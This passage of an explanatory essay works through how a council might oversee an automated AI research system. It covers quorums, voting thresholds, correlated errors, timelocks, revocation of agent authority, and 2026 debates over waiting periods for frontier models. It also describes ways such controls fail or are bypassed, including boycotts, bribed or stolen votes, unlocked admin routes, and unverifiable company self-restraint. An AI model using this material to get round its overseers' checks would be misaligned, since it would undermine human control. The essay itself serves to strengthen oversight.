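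An outside body could also take over, but only if it has the authority to do so. New York passed a law to let a state board handle private-sector labour disputes when the NLRB lacked a quorum. National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for July 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court permanently blocked the law because federal labour law overrides it. Similarly, staff would have no duty to obey a substitute AI oversight panel that the charter doesn't provide for.

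A charter can also base the quorum on *filled seats*. If the council's quorum were two-thirds of the members in office, it would be six with nine members and three with four. The council could keep meeting despite vacancies, but with only three members present, two votes would pass ordinary business. If the company's chief executive controlled appointments, she could leave five seats empty and keep the four members she found easiest to deal with. A fixed quorum of six would stop those four from acting for the full council, but it would also leave the AI system without a working council.

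A mixed rule reduces the danger. For ordinary business and decisions to tighten restrictions on the system, the quorum could be based on filled seats, with a minimum of four members. Decisions to loosen restrictions would still need seven votes out of all nine seats. With two vacancies, all seven remaining members would have to agree to give the system more freedom, and with three vacancies the body could not do so at all. The chief executive would then have a reason to fill the seats if she wanted the system to gain permissions.

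### What the system does while nobody can decide

When the labour board lost its quorum, pending cases were put on hold. But an automated research system keeps running experiments under the permissions it already has, so the charter must specify a default state for the system while the council cannot meet.

The mildest default is a freeze, in which existing permissions continue and the system gets no new ones. Both US boards did something similar by continuing work already under way. For the AI council, a freeze requires that unanswered requests count as refused. A freeze disrupts little, but a permission that was safe when granted may become dangerous within months if the system gets new tools or someone discovers a new flaw. It also gives anyone who likes the current permissions a reason to keep the seats empty.

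If the system instead stops as soon as the quorum fails, four members who failed to win a vote to shut it down could shut it down anyway by staying away. A research project might lose some weeks of work, but a sudden stop could hurt people if the system schedules hospital staff or balances a power grid.

A gradual reduction avoids both extremes. If the council has held no valid meeting for 30 days, the research system's 24-hour limit on experiments it runs without asking could fall to 4 hours, and after 90 days the system could finish its current work and stop. Software should apply these limits by counting from the last valid meeting, because a council without a quorum cannot vote to impose them. The delay gives the company time to fill the seats and makes a short boycott less effective. The 30- and 90-day periods are illustrative, and a system that could do serious damage in a day would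 need much shorter ones.

Under the council's existing charter, three members can stop the system, but the stop lapses after 14 days unless five confirm it. If only four members remain in office, they can't confirm a stop even if all four support it, so the system would restart on the fifteenth day with too few members to oversee it. Suspending the 14-day limit whenever fewer than five seats are filled would close this gap.

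## Voting thresholds and the errors they allow

Once enough members take part in a vote, the voting threshold determines which mistakes the council is likely to make. When the research system asks for more freedom, the council can approve a dangerous request or refuse a harmless one. A higher threshold makes dangerous approvals rarer and mistaken refusals more common. Whoever writes the charter therefore has to decide how many harmless requests the council should refuse to avoid approving a dangerous one.

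### Counting the errors

Suppose each of *n* members votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *j* of them vote yes is C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. Adding these terms gives the chance of at least *k* yes votes:

P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

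Suppose that all nine members vote and that each misjudges a request with probability 0.2, whether it is dangerous or harmless. If approval needs five votes, the council approves a dangerous request when at least five members err, which happens 2.0% of the time. Blocking a harmless request also takes at least five errors, so it is equally likely. If approval needs seven votes, at least seven members must err to approve a dangerous request, and the chance falls to 0.03%. But three errors are then enough to block a harmless request, which happens 26% of the time.

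| Votes needed, of nine | Approves a dangerous request | Blocks a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26.2% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56.4% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 86.6% |

The error rate of 0.2 is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If each member errs with probability 0.3, the seven-vote rule approves 0.43% of dangerous requests and blocks 54% of harmless ones.

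### The price of a higher threshold

Raising the threshold from six to seven changes the outcome only when exactly six members approve. For a harmless request, this means three members have erred, which happens 17.6% of the time. For a dangerous one, six have erred, which happens 0.275% of the time. If the two kinds of request arrive equally often, the stricter rule therefore blocks 64 extra harmless requests for each extra dangerous one. The stricter rule is worth having only if a dangerous approval does at least 64 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. If just one request in twenty is dangerous, it must do about 1,200 times as much damage.

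Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a general formula for this trade-off. They calculate a rule's loss as the chance of blocking a good proposal plus κ times the chance of accepting a bad one. The weight κ is how many times worse a bad acceptance is than a mistaken refusal, multiplied by the odds that a proposal is bad. For the council, a threshold of five is best when κ is between ¼ and 4, six when it is between 4 and 64, and seven when it is between 64 and 1,024.

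In this preprint, Li and Hai tested the idea on committees of language models, which voted to approve or reject items in four kinds of task, including fact-checking and code review. Choosing each committee's threshold according to how serious each kind of error was, instead of always using a simple majority, cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on the preprint's scale. The 28 models cast 174,384 votes on items with known answers, so Li and Hai could estimate the error rates. A human council rarely has such a record, but its members can at least state how much worse they think one kind of error is than the other and check whether their threshold fits.

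A weight in the hundreds is plausible for the research system because the company can resubmit a blocked request with better evidence but cannot undo a harmful experiment. A refusal that delays a medical treatment does more harm and would justify a lower threshold.

### Easy to stop, hard to loosen

A council voting on an emergency stop can miss a real danger or stop the system when there is no danger. Suppose each member recognises a real danger with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1, again independently of the others.

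| Votes needed to stop | Real dangers stopped | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 99.6% | 22.5% |
| 3 of 9 | 97.5% | 5.3% |
| 4 of 9 | 90.1% | 0.83% |
| 5 of 9 | 73.3% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 23.2% | 0.0003% |

If a stop required seven votes, as a loosening decision does, the council would let more than three-quarters of real dangers continue. The thresholds differ because, in both cases, the worse error is the one that leaves the system with too much freedom. The council makes that error when it wrongly approves a loosening or fails to approve a needed tightening, so loosening should require many votes and tightening few.

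The best threshold for stopping a system depends on how often warnings are real and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose members consider 100 warnings a year and one is real. If three votes are enough to stop the system, they would expect about five false stops a year and would almost certainly catch the real danger. Although most stops would be mistaken, three would still be the best threshold if a missed danger did between 60 and 800 times as much harm as a false stop. If the two errors were equally harmful, the best threshold would be five. They could be equally harmful for a system that schedules hospital staff, because stopping it suddenly is also dangerous.

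The 14-day limit makes a low threshold less harmful, because a stop lasts longer only if five members confirm it. If members vote again on the same evidence, five will rarely confirm a false stop, but they will confirm only about three-quarters of correct ones. The council therefore needs to investigate during the 14 days. If the investigation raises each member's chance of recognising a real danger to 0.8, at least five will recognise it 98% of the time.

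### Three members against six

These rules let any three members obstruct useful work. They can block every loosening decision, and they can stop the system even when the other six think it is safe. Under the current charter, they could also order a new stop whenever the old one lapsed, and 26 stops of 14 days would cover almost the whole year. They might do this in good faith, because they believe the research should not exist. The council passes 74% of harmless requests when all nine members judge them on their merits, but 50% if one member always votes no, and 21% if two do.

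The simplest defence is to restrict repeated stops. The charter could require five votes to stop the work again on the same grounds after one stop has lapsed unconfirmed. Three members could then delay the work by two weeks but not end it.

The thresholds also prevent the losers of a vote to loosen from ordering a stop on their own. When a loosening decision gets seven of the nine votes, at most two members did not support it, and a stop needs three. But after a 7–2 vote, only one member has to change their mind for a stop to pass. If a stop needed four votes, two members would have to change their minds. The council would then make fewer false stops (0.83% instead of 5.3%), but would also stop fewer real dangers (90.1% instead of 97.5%).

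*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how the people affected by an AI agent might govern it. These people spend a special currency for or against the agent. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so five people who give 4 each (a score of 100) outweigh one who gives 36 (a score of 36). The agent starts only if its supporters lead by a set margin, and it keeps running until the lead falls below a second, smaller margin. The gap between the two margins prevents small shifts in opinion from repeatedly switching the agent on and off.

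This protects a running agent much better than the council's rules do, because a small minority cannot stop it. It also lets an agent continue with less support than it needed to start. Chandra and colleagues propose their scheme only for agents whose effects people can reverse, and they let an independently certified safety limit override any amount of support. They prove results about the model but do not test it on people.

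A high threshold for loosening also protects the council from corruption. Suppose someone bribes three members to approve a dangerous request, and each of the other six wrongly approves it with probability 0.2. If approval takes five votes, the briber needs at least two of the six to err and succeeds 34% of the time. If it takes seven, the briber needs at least four to err and succeeds 1.7% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if a thief steals three members' electronic keys and votes with them. A competitor who buys three votes can still meet the low threshold and stop the system, but the damage lasts only until the stop lapses.

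### Condorcet's jury theorem

The calculations so far suggest that nine fallible people can be much more reliable than one. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a general result of this kind in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right independently and with the same probability, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

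Such voters are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer. The wrong side may come up more often by luck in a few tosses, but this becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The theorem also implies that adding members makes the group worse when each is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

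Condorcet's result applies to majority votes, so it does not carry over directly to the council's seven-vote rule. Suppose a very large council still required seven-ninths of its members (about 78%) to approve a request. If each member recognised harmless requests 80% of the time, the council would approve nearly all of them. At 75%, it would block nearly all of them, even though each member was usually right.

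The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer independent of the vote, as when members judge whether an experiment would leak data. There may be no such answer to whether the company should pursue a line of research at all, in which case a large majority indicates only that the voters agree.

Independence is the condition that fails most often. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it does not make their errors independent. Members read the same evidence, have similar training and sit in the same hot or noisy room, so if one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

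According to the encyclopedia, this problem is hard to repair. Theorists can assume that votes are independent once the shared circumstances are fixed, so that members who have read the same report make errors independently. But the theorem then requires each member to be right more than half the time in every set of circumstances, even when the report is misleading, which is implausible. The entry concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but that very large groups do not become infallible.

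### When everyone reads the same faulty report

To see the effect of shared errors, suppose that for 10% of dangerous requests, one faulty safety report misleads all nine council members into voting yes. For the other 90%, each member errs independently with probability 0.2. The chance that the council approves a dangerous request is then 0.1 + 0.9 × P, where P is the chance of approval when members err independently.

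| Votes needed | Independent errors only | With a faulty report 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 10.03% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | just over 10% |

The council approves more than 10% of dangerous requests at any threshold, even though its members are right about such requests 72% of the time, which looks accurate enough for Condorcet's jury theorem. Raising the threshold from five to seven now lowers the approval rate for dangerous requests by less than two percentage points, while the council still blocks 26% of harmless requests. Adding members does not bring the rate below 10% either. The council is still better than one person, who would approve 28% of dangerous requests.

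A common-cause error can also prevent an emergency stop. If a broken monitor hides one danger in ten from every member, a rule requiring three votes to stop the system stops 87.7% of dangers instead of 97.5%. Letting any single member stop the system would still miss the hidden dangers, but a check from an unrelated source could catch them. If two reports fail independently, each for 10% of dangerous requests, and members refuse whenever the reports disagree, both reports mislead them on only 1% of dangerous requests.

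Judges usually share only some of their errors. Li and Hai model this by giving each judge a score that includes a component common to all the judges. If each judge is right with probability *p* and the scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ) as more judges are added, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, that limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single judge. A correlation of 0.6 is close to the average they measured between openly available models from different families. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the typical correlation was almost 1, so a committee of copies was barely more accurate than a single copy.

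Accounting for these correlations when choosing a threshold reduced their average loss further, from 52.50 to 50.77, a much smaller gain than the one from weighing the losses from different errors. These figures come from AI judges, and the correlation between members of a human council could be higher or lower.

### Experiments with crews and groups

Automated advice is a likely source of common-cause error because every member may see the same recommendation. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had failed to report, and as likely to follow the aid when other information contradicted it.

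Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 144 students worked in a simulated cockpit, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. They had to respond to gauges and map positions with help from an automated monitor, which failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told them that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

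Two people who each missed events at that rate independently would both have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The pairs missed far more than that, partly because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and only the pilot pressed the buttons. They were sharing a job, not casting separate votes. An oversight council whose members have other full-time jobs may be in a similar position.

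Students whose training warned them about automation bias and its typical errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must check every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, had no significant effect. None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed.

Discussion can increase a group's dependence on a machine. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used. The experiment compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three, who discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

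| Result | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Groups accepted more of the program's good advice and more of its bad advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The chat logs suggest that groups accepted more advice partly because some let the program decide when members could not agree. One participant proposed, "let's just go with the machine." A council that counts votes does not need such a tiebreaker, because a motion without enough votes fails.

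Groups were, however, more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the program, and their accuracy differed less by race. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging the cases relied less on the program but were not more accurate. Choosing a diverse council may therefore reduce its dependence on AI advice without improving its decisions.

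Other teams have been harder to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with advice from two AI systems. Wrong advice misled teams that had started with the right answer only 1.7% of the time, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected correct advice 64.5% of the time. A council that consults several AI systems faces the same danger if it treats any agreement as independent support.

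AI advice can also make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied people learning to diagnose cancer and combined their diagnoses by majority vote. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majorities 70.5%. Three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached 75.6% by majority vote, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain. When AI assisted people during the diagnosis, individuals reached 75.5% and majorities 82.6%, close to the 84.9% expected from independent judges, because the remaining mistakes were more varied. Unlike Chiang's groups, these people did not discuss the cases, which may partly explain the difference.

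A council would still have trouble if most of its members could not recognise bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. They overrode the wrong advice 43.8% of the time in one version of the experiment and 35.4% of the time in another. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

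Suppose council members overrode wrong advice at the better of those rates, independently of each other. If the AI wrongly recommended granting a dangerous permission, a five-vote rule would approve it 65% of the time, compared with 56% for a single member. A seven-vote rule would approve it 17% of the time. The higher threshold helps because all members receive the same bad advice but not all of them accept it. The error rate comes from people doing a different task, so the calculation shows the effect of the threshold and does not predict what a real council would do.

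Advice also affects whether people vote at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who saw AI advice suspended judgement much less often, and that raising the stakes did not significantly change this effect. It also reports that accuracy fell by 17 percentage points without stakes and 11 with them. When the council votes on a loosening decision, an abstention has the same effect as a no, so advice that turns an abstention into a yes weakens the protection the seven-vote threshold is supposed to give.

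Software can help a group without recommending an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), language models facilitated the discussions of groups choosing among candidates. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of two conditions with one. More than four in ten of the assisted groups still chose wrongly. The improvement was larger than the one Chiang's groups showed over individuals, though the tasks were different.

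### Two people checking one match

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, at least two people must separately verify and confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd, before an organisation may act on it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

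The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

In voting terms, this is a two-of-two threshold. If each checker independently confirms 20% of false matches, both confirm the same false match 4% of the time. If each also independently rejects 20% of true matches, the pair rejects 36% of them. The rule favours the person the software has identified, which makes sense when confirming a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation.

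The 4% figure assumes that the two checkers err independently, which the law only partly ensures. The word "separately" should stop one checker from copying the other, but both may be looking at the same blurred photograph. If poor photographs mislead both checkers in 10% of false matches, and the 4% rate holds for the rest, they will confirm 13.6% of false matches. The act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one to be the person operating the system. An operator who has already accepted the match adds little as a checker. An organisation could make the second check more useful by withholding the operator's conclusion and the software's confidence score until the second checker has compared the images.

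## Timelocks: the delay between a decision and its effect

A high voting threshold gives little protection when one faulty report misleads the whole council, but somebody may find the fault a day after the vote. The council's decisions to loosen restrictions on the system take effect only after a 48-hour timelock, so that person can report the fault before the system gains new permissions. The delay helps only if someone examines the decision during that time and someone has the power to cancel it.

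### From approval to execution

Blockchain groups built timelocks because their votes can have immediate and irreversible effects. When a DAO replaces the program that holds its members' money, the new program could move that money within seconds.

*An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (Stiehle, Inozemtsev and Weber, 2026) describes a design for organisations that share an application but don't fully trust each other. One organisation proposes a new version of the code, then each organisation runs private tests on it and votes. If enough vote in favour, an optional timelock holds the new version in a queue for a set time before it can replace the old one. Stiehle and colleagues built the software and evaluated its feasibility, correctness and cost, but not how well organisations would use the waiting time.

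The same steps work for a council, although people have to do some of what a program does on a blockchain.

| Step | On a blockchain | In the council of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Votes reach the threshold | Seven of the nine seats vote in favour |
| Queue | A program stores the exact action and the earliest time it can run | The secretary registers the exact wording and the earliest time |
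| Publish | Anyone can read the queue | The secretary sends the entry to all members, staff and outside examiners |
| Wait | The program rejects attempts to run the action early | The permissions software rejects the change for 48 hours |
| Execute | Someone triggers the action after the wait | Staff apply the new permission |
| Cancel | An authorised person deletes the entry | The council votes to withdraw its approval |
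| Expire | The entry lapses if nobody executes it in time | The approval lapses after, say, seven days |

Expiry is easy to overlook. Suppose the council approves longer experiments in January but the staff never switch them on. In June the research system gets access to new laboratory equipment, and a manager remembers the approval. Without an expiry date, she could still use it, even though nobody has reconsidered it with the new equipment in mind. On Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, an approved action expires if nobody runs it within 14 days after its delay ends. The standard timelock program from OpenZeppelin, a company whose code many blockchain projects reuse, sets no such limit, so an approved action stays available until someone runs or cancels it.

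The action that runs must also be the one that people examined. Stiehle and colleagues ensure this with a *hash*, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The new program's address on the blockchain depends on the hash of its code, so each organisation can confirm that the version at that address is the one it tested. The council could publish the hash of the file that sets the system's permissions. If someone added rented machines to the file after the vote, the hash would no longer match and the software could reject the file.

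### Three periods that people confuse

A *voting delay* is the time between a proposal and the start of voting, and a *voting period* is the time during which people can vote. The timelock begins only after voters approve the proposal. Compound's established arrangement allows about two days for the voting delay, three for the voting period and two for the timelock, so a change takes at least a week.

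In the council, the five days' notice serves as the voting delay, and the vote itself takes a few minutes at the meeting. The further two days after the vote are still useful, even though members have already had five days to read the proposal, because only then does everyone know whether it passed, what will change and when. Before the vote, outsiders have little reason to study a proposal they expect to fail, and a faction can hide its support until the last moment.

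A long voting delay cannot replace a timelock if the vote itself goes wrong. If a thief uses seven members' electronic keys to approve a permission, the fraud becomes visible only when the votes appear, and without a timelock the permission takes effect at the same moment.

### Leaving or cancelling

In the design by Stiehle and colleagues, the delay mainly lets an organisation that dislikes an approved change withdraw its money before the change takes effect. The design also requires that nobody can repudiate a consensus once the organisations have reached it.

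Most people affected by an AI system have no such exit. If the research system gains permission to run a dangerous experiment, people living near the laboratory cannot move away within 48 hours. The delay helps them only if someone can cancel the decision before it takes effect, so an AI council's charter has to name who can. The council can always reverse itself, and the charter may also give a veto to someone outside the council.

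### Closing the faster routes

A timelock offers no protection if people can get the same result without it. An engineer with an administrator's password might change the research system's permissions directly. A manager might describe a new permission as routine maintenance, which needs no council vote. The council might have delegated small changes to a committee whose decisions take effect immediately, and these changes can add up to a large one.

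Blockchain projects have this weakness too. Stiehle and colleagues found that a single party often controls the process that installs new versions, even though the applications run on many computers. In their own design, only the registry that follows the vote can install a valid version. The equivalent for the council is a single piece of software that must handle every change of permission, whoever requests it.

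The timelock must also apply to decisions that change its length. Otherwise a majority could cut the delay from 48 hours to zero and grant the new permission minutes later. Compound's and OpenZeppelin's timelock programs both accept a new delay only as an action that has gone through the queue, so anyone who wants to shorten the delay must first wait out the old one, in public view.

This rule alone gives only one warning, because once a cut to zero has taken effect, every later decision takes effect immediately. Compound therefore also wrote limits into the program's code that keep the delay between two and 30 days. The council's charter could set a minimum delay of 48 hours for loosening decisions and let the council lengthen the delay at once, since a longer delay gives the system no new freedom. The charter would also need to set a maximum, or a hostile majority could postpone every new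 permission for years.

### How long the delay should be

The delay must be longer than the total time people need to notice a decision, understand it, convene, vote and cancel it. If any one of these steps finishes too late, the work done in the others is wasted. For the council, the charter's authors might estimate:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Members and examiners notice the decision | 2 |
| They work out what it would allow | 24 |
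| The council convenes | 12 |
| It discusses the problem and votes | 4 |
| Staff cancel the change and confirm that it has not taken effect | 1 |
| **Total** | **43** |

A 48-hour delay leaves five hours to spare. The delay starts when the chair announces the result, so if the secretary publishes the decision eight hours late, that margin is gone. It would be safer to start the delay when the last member receives the record.

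Other rules in the charter can make the estimate useless. Loosening decisions need five days' notice. If a motion to cancel one needed the same notice, the permission would take effect three days before the council could vote to cancel it, so the charter should exempt these motions from the notice period. Weekends cause a similar problem. If the council approves a permission at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks at the record until 9 a.m. on Monday, the permission will already have been in force for 16 hours. The charter could count only working hours, or forbid a timelock from ending before the second working day.

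The 24 hours for understanding cover only one decision. The other steps take 19 hours, which leaves 29 of the 48 hours for understanding. If the council approves five complicated permissions in one afternoon and has one expert to examine them, she can finish only one in time for the council to cancel it. A charter can prevent this by limiting how many loosening decisions may wait at once.

It also matters whether the 43 hours are a worst case or an average. Suppose they are an average, and that the times for understanding and convening vary independently, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 hours, while the other steps take fixed times. The total then has a standard deviation of √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2 hours. If the total is normally distributed, the council will take longer than 48 hours about 24% of the time. A delay of 60 hours would cut that to about 1%.

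The extra 12 hours also delay every harmless permission. If one approved decision in 50 should be cancelled, the longer delay would stop a bad permission about once in every 213 decisions. The longer delay is worthwhile if a bad permission does more than about 210 times as much harm as a 12-hour wait for a good one. That is easy to believe for a research system whose experiments can run a little later, but it would be harder to defend for a system that needs permission to reroute ambulances during a flood.

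Even a long enough delay doesn't ensure that the council will reverse its decision. If all nine members voted and seven approved the permission, cancelling it takes five votes at another full meeting, so three of the seven have to change their votes. They will do so only if new evidence emerges during the delay.

### When a cancellation races an action

The same rule applies when people withdraw an AI agent's authority while one of its actions is in progress. Suppose the research system can pay for rented computers. At 12:00:00 it sends a mistaken payment, which takes 30 seconds to go through. A member of staff notices within ten seconds and revokes the system's authority to pay, but the revocation also takes 30 seconds. The payment completes at 12:00:30, and the revocation takes effect at 12:00:40, too late to stop it.

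If large payments had to wait an hour before they could go through, she could easily revoke the system's authority in time. In general, revocation succeeds if noticing and revoking together take less time than the delay and execution together. The payment software must also check the system's authority when it executes the payment, because a check made only when the payment joins the queue would miss a later revocation.

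Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a preprint on identity for AI agents, argue that settling a dispute after an agent has acted is often too late. In decentralised finance, where programs lend and trade without a bank, one malicious output from an agent can instantly empty a shared pool of funds. They criticise an earlier proposal that left such disputes to a vote. Their framework ties each agent to a responsible person and gives it authority for a limited time. The threats they list include an agent that exceeds its budget or keeps acting after its authority has ended.

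An expiry date on the agent's authority works even when nobody notices a problem, but it cannot stop a harmful action that the agent takes before that date. Somebody must be able to revoke the authority early, and a council that needs 43 hours is too slow to do it. The council could authorise staff on duty to cancel individual payments, while still deciding itself whether the system may make payments at all. Withdrawals of authority are tightening decisions and should skip the timelock, because every hour of delay leaves the system with a power it should no longer have.

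### Waiting periods for new AI models

In 2026 AI companies and governments began to discuss fixed delays for new models. These delays resemble timelocks on the *use* of a model, and start when the developer finishes training it or wants to release it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation and lists five principles. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, without people directing the work.

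The proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the idea to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (the essay, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic can still use the model for safety research straight away. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports Amodei as saying that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work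 on the next.

Other proposals delay a model's public release but leave the company free to use it internally. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body and a review of up to 30 days before release. A US executive order had created a voluntary 30-day review window in June. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

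The two kinds of wait address different dangers. Reviewers can find out before release whether criminals could misuse a model, but their review doesn't limit the company's own use of the model to speed up research. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits that internal use but doesn't by itself keep the model from customers.

### How much time a wait gains

The 14-day wait drew immediate criticism for being too short. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

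Even that overstates the gain if research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They explain that researchers keep working with the best model the company has already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They contrast this result with the hope in Amodei's September essay that pacing might gain a year or two.

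How much research time is lost while waiting for a new model depends on how useful the old one is. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with the old model as it would with no AI, and twice as fast with the new one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 10.5 days with the new one, so they lose 3.5 days. If the two models were equally useful, researchers would lose no time. This calculation leaves out how early losses postpone later gains, which a full model of AI progress has to include.

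The figures of 126 and 37 days depend on one forecasting model's assumptions, and nobody has yet observed the kind of progress it describes. The underlying point also applies to the council, whose timelock delays a new permission while the research system keeps using its old ones. If the old permissions are already dangerous, the council has to tighten them, because a longer timelock won't help.

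In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is much too short for the country to do this alone. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If he is right, a wait of 60 or 90 days is no substitute for such an agreement, though it might still help people catch a particular dangerous model.

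### A delay that a company imposes on itself

Anthropic's wait differs from a blockchain timelock in who enforces it. Anyone can check a public blockchain to see whether a program has run early, but outsiders cannot see what a company does with a model on its own computers, so they have to take its word that it waited.

The usual answer is to give outsiders access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent examiners who are supposed to have employee-like access. They could compare the date training ended with logs of staff use of the model. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also suspects that an unwilling company could game mandatory risk reports without much difficulty. An evaluator who sees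 only the logs the company selects can confirm that those logs show no violation, which is much weaker evidence than a public ledger.

The company also decides what the wait covers. Anthropic's applies to each model that "advances the frontier", so someone has to judge whether a new version does so or is merely an update. The exemption for safety work leaves even more to judgement. If researchers use the new model to find out why an older one loses track of long tasks, their results could make future models both easier to supervise and more capable. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the research is aimed at, which an outsider can hardly check.

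A narrower exemption would be easier to verify. Before training ends, the company could register a list of safety projects that may use the new model, and its software could reject every other research use until the wait is over. An evaluator could then compare the logs with the list instead of guessing at anyone's intentions. However, an urgent safety project missing from the list would need special permission. The council could use the same method for the research system by listing the experiments exempt from a delay and delaying all others.

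Competition also makes delay difficult. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. It points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Reuters likewise connects investor pressure with the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90. Anthropic had gone public that month.

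This objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the wait achieves almost nothing, because if 14 days barely slow Anthropic down, they also give its rivals very little. The competitive disadvantage becomes serious when the wait is long enough that it might make a real difference, and for waits that long Amodei proposes a law that would bind every company in its jurisdiction. He also believes that responsible companies can pull others along by attracting staff and customers, which he calls a race to the top. A law is more dependable because it doesn't require each company to trust that the others will wait. It would not bind developers in China, which is why Lifland puts international agreement first.

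### Using the time

Amodei wrote in September that companies "must make wise use of the time" they gain. A company learns nothing new about a model by leaving it unused and untested for 14 days.

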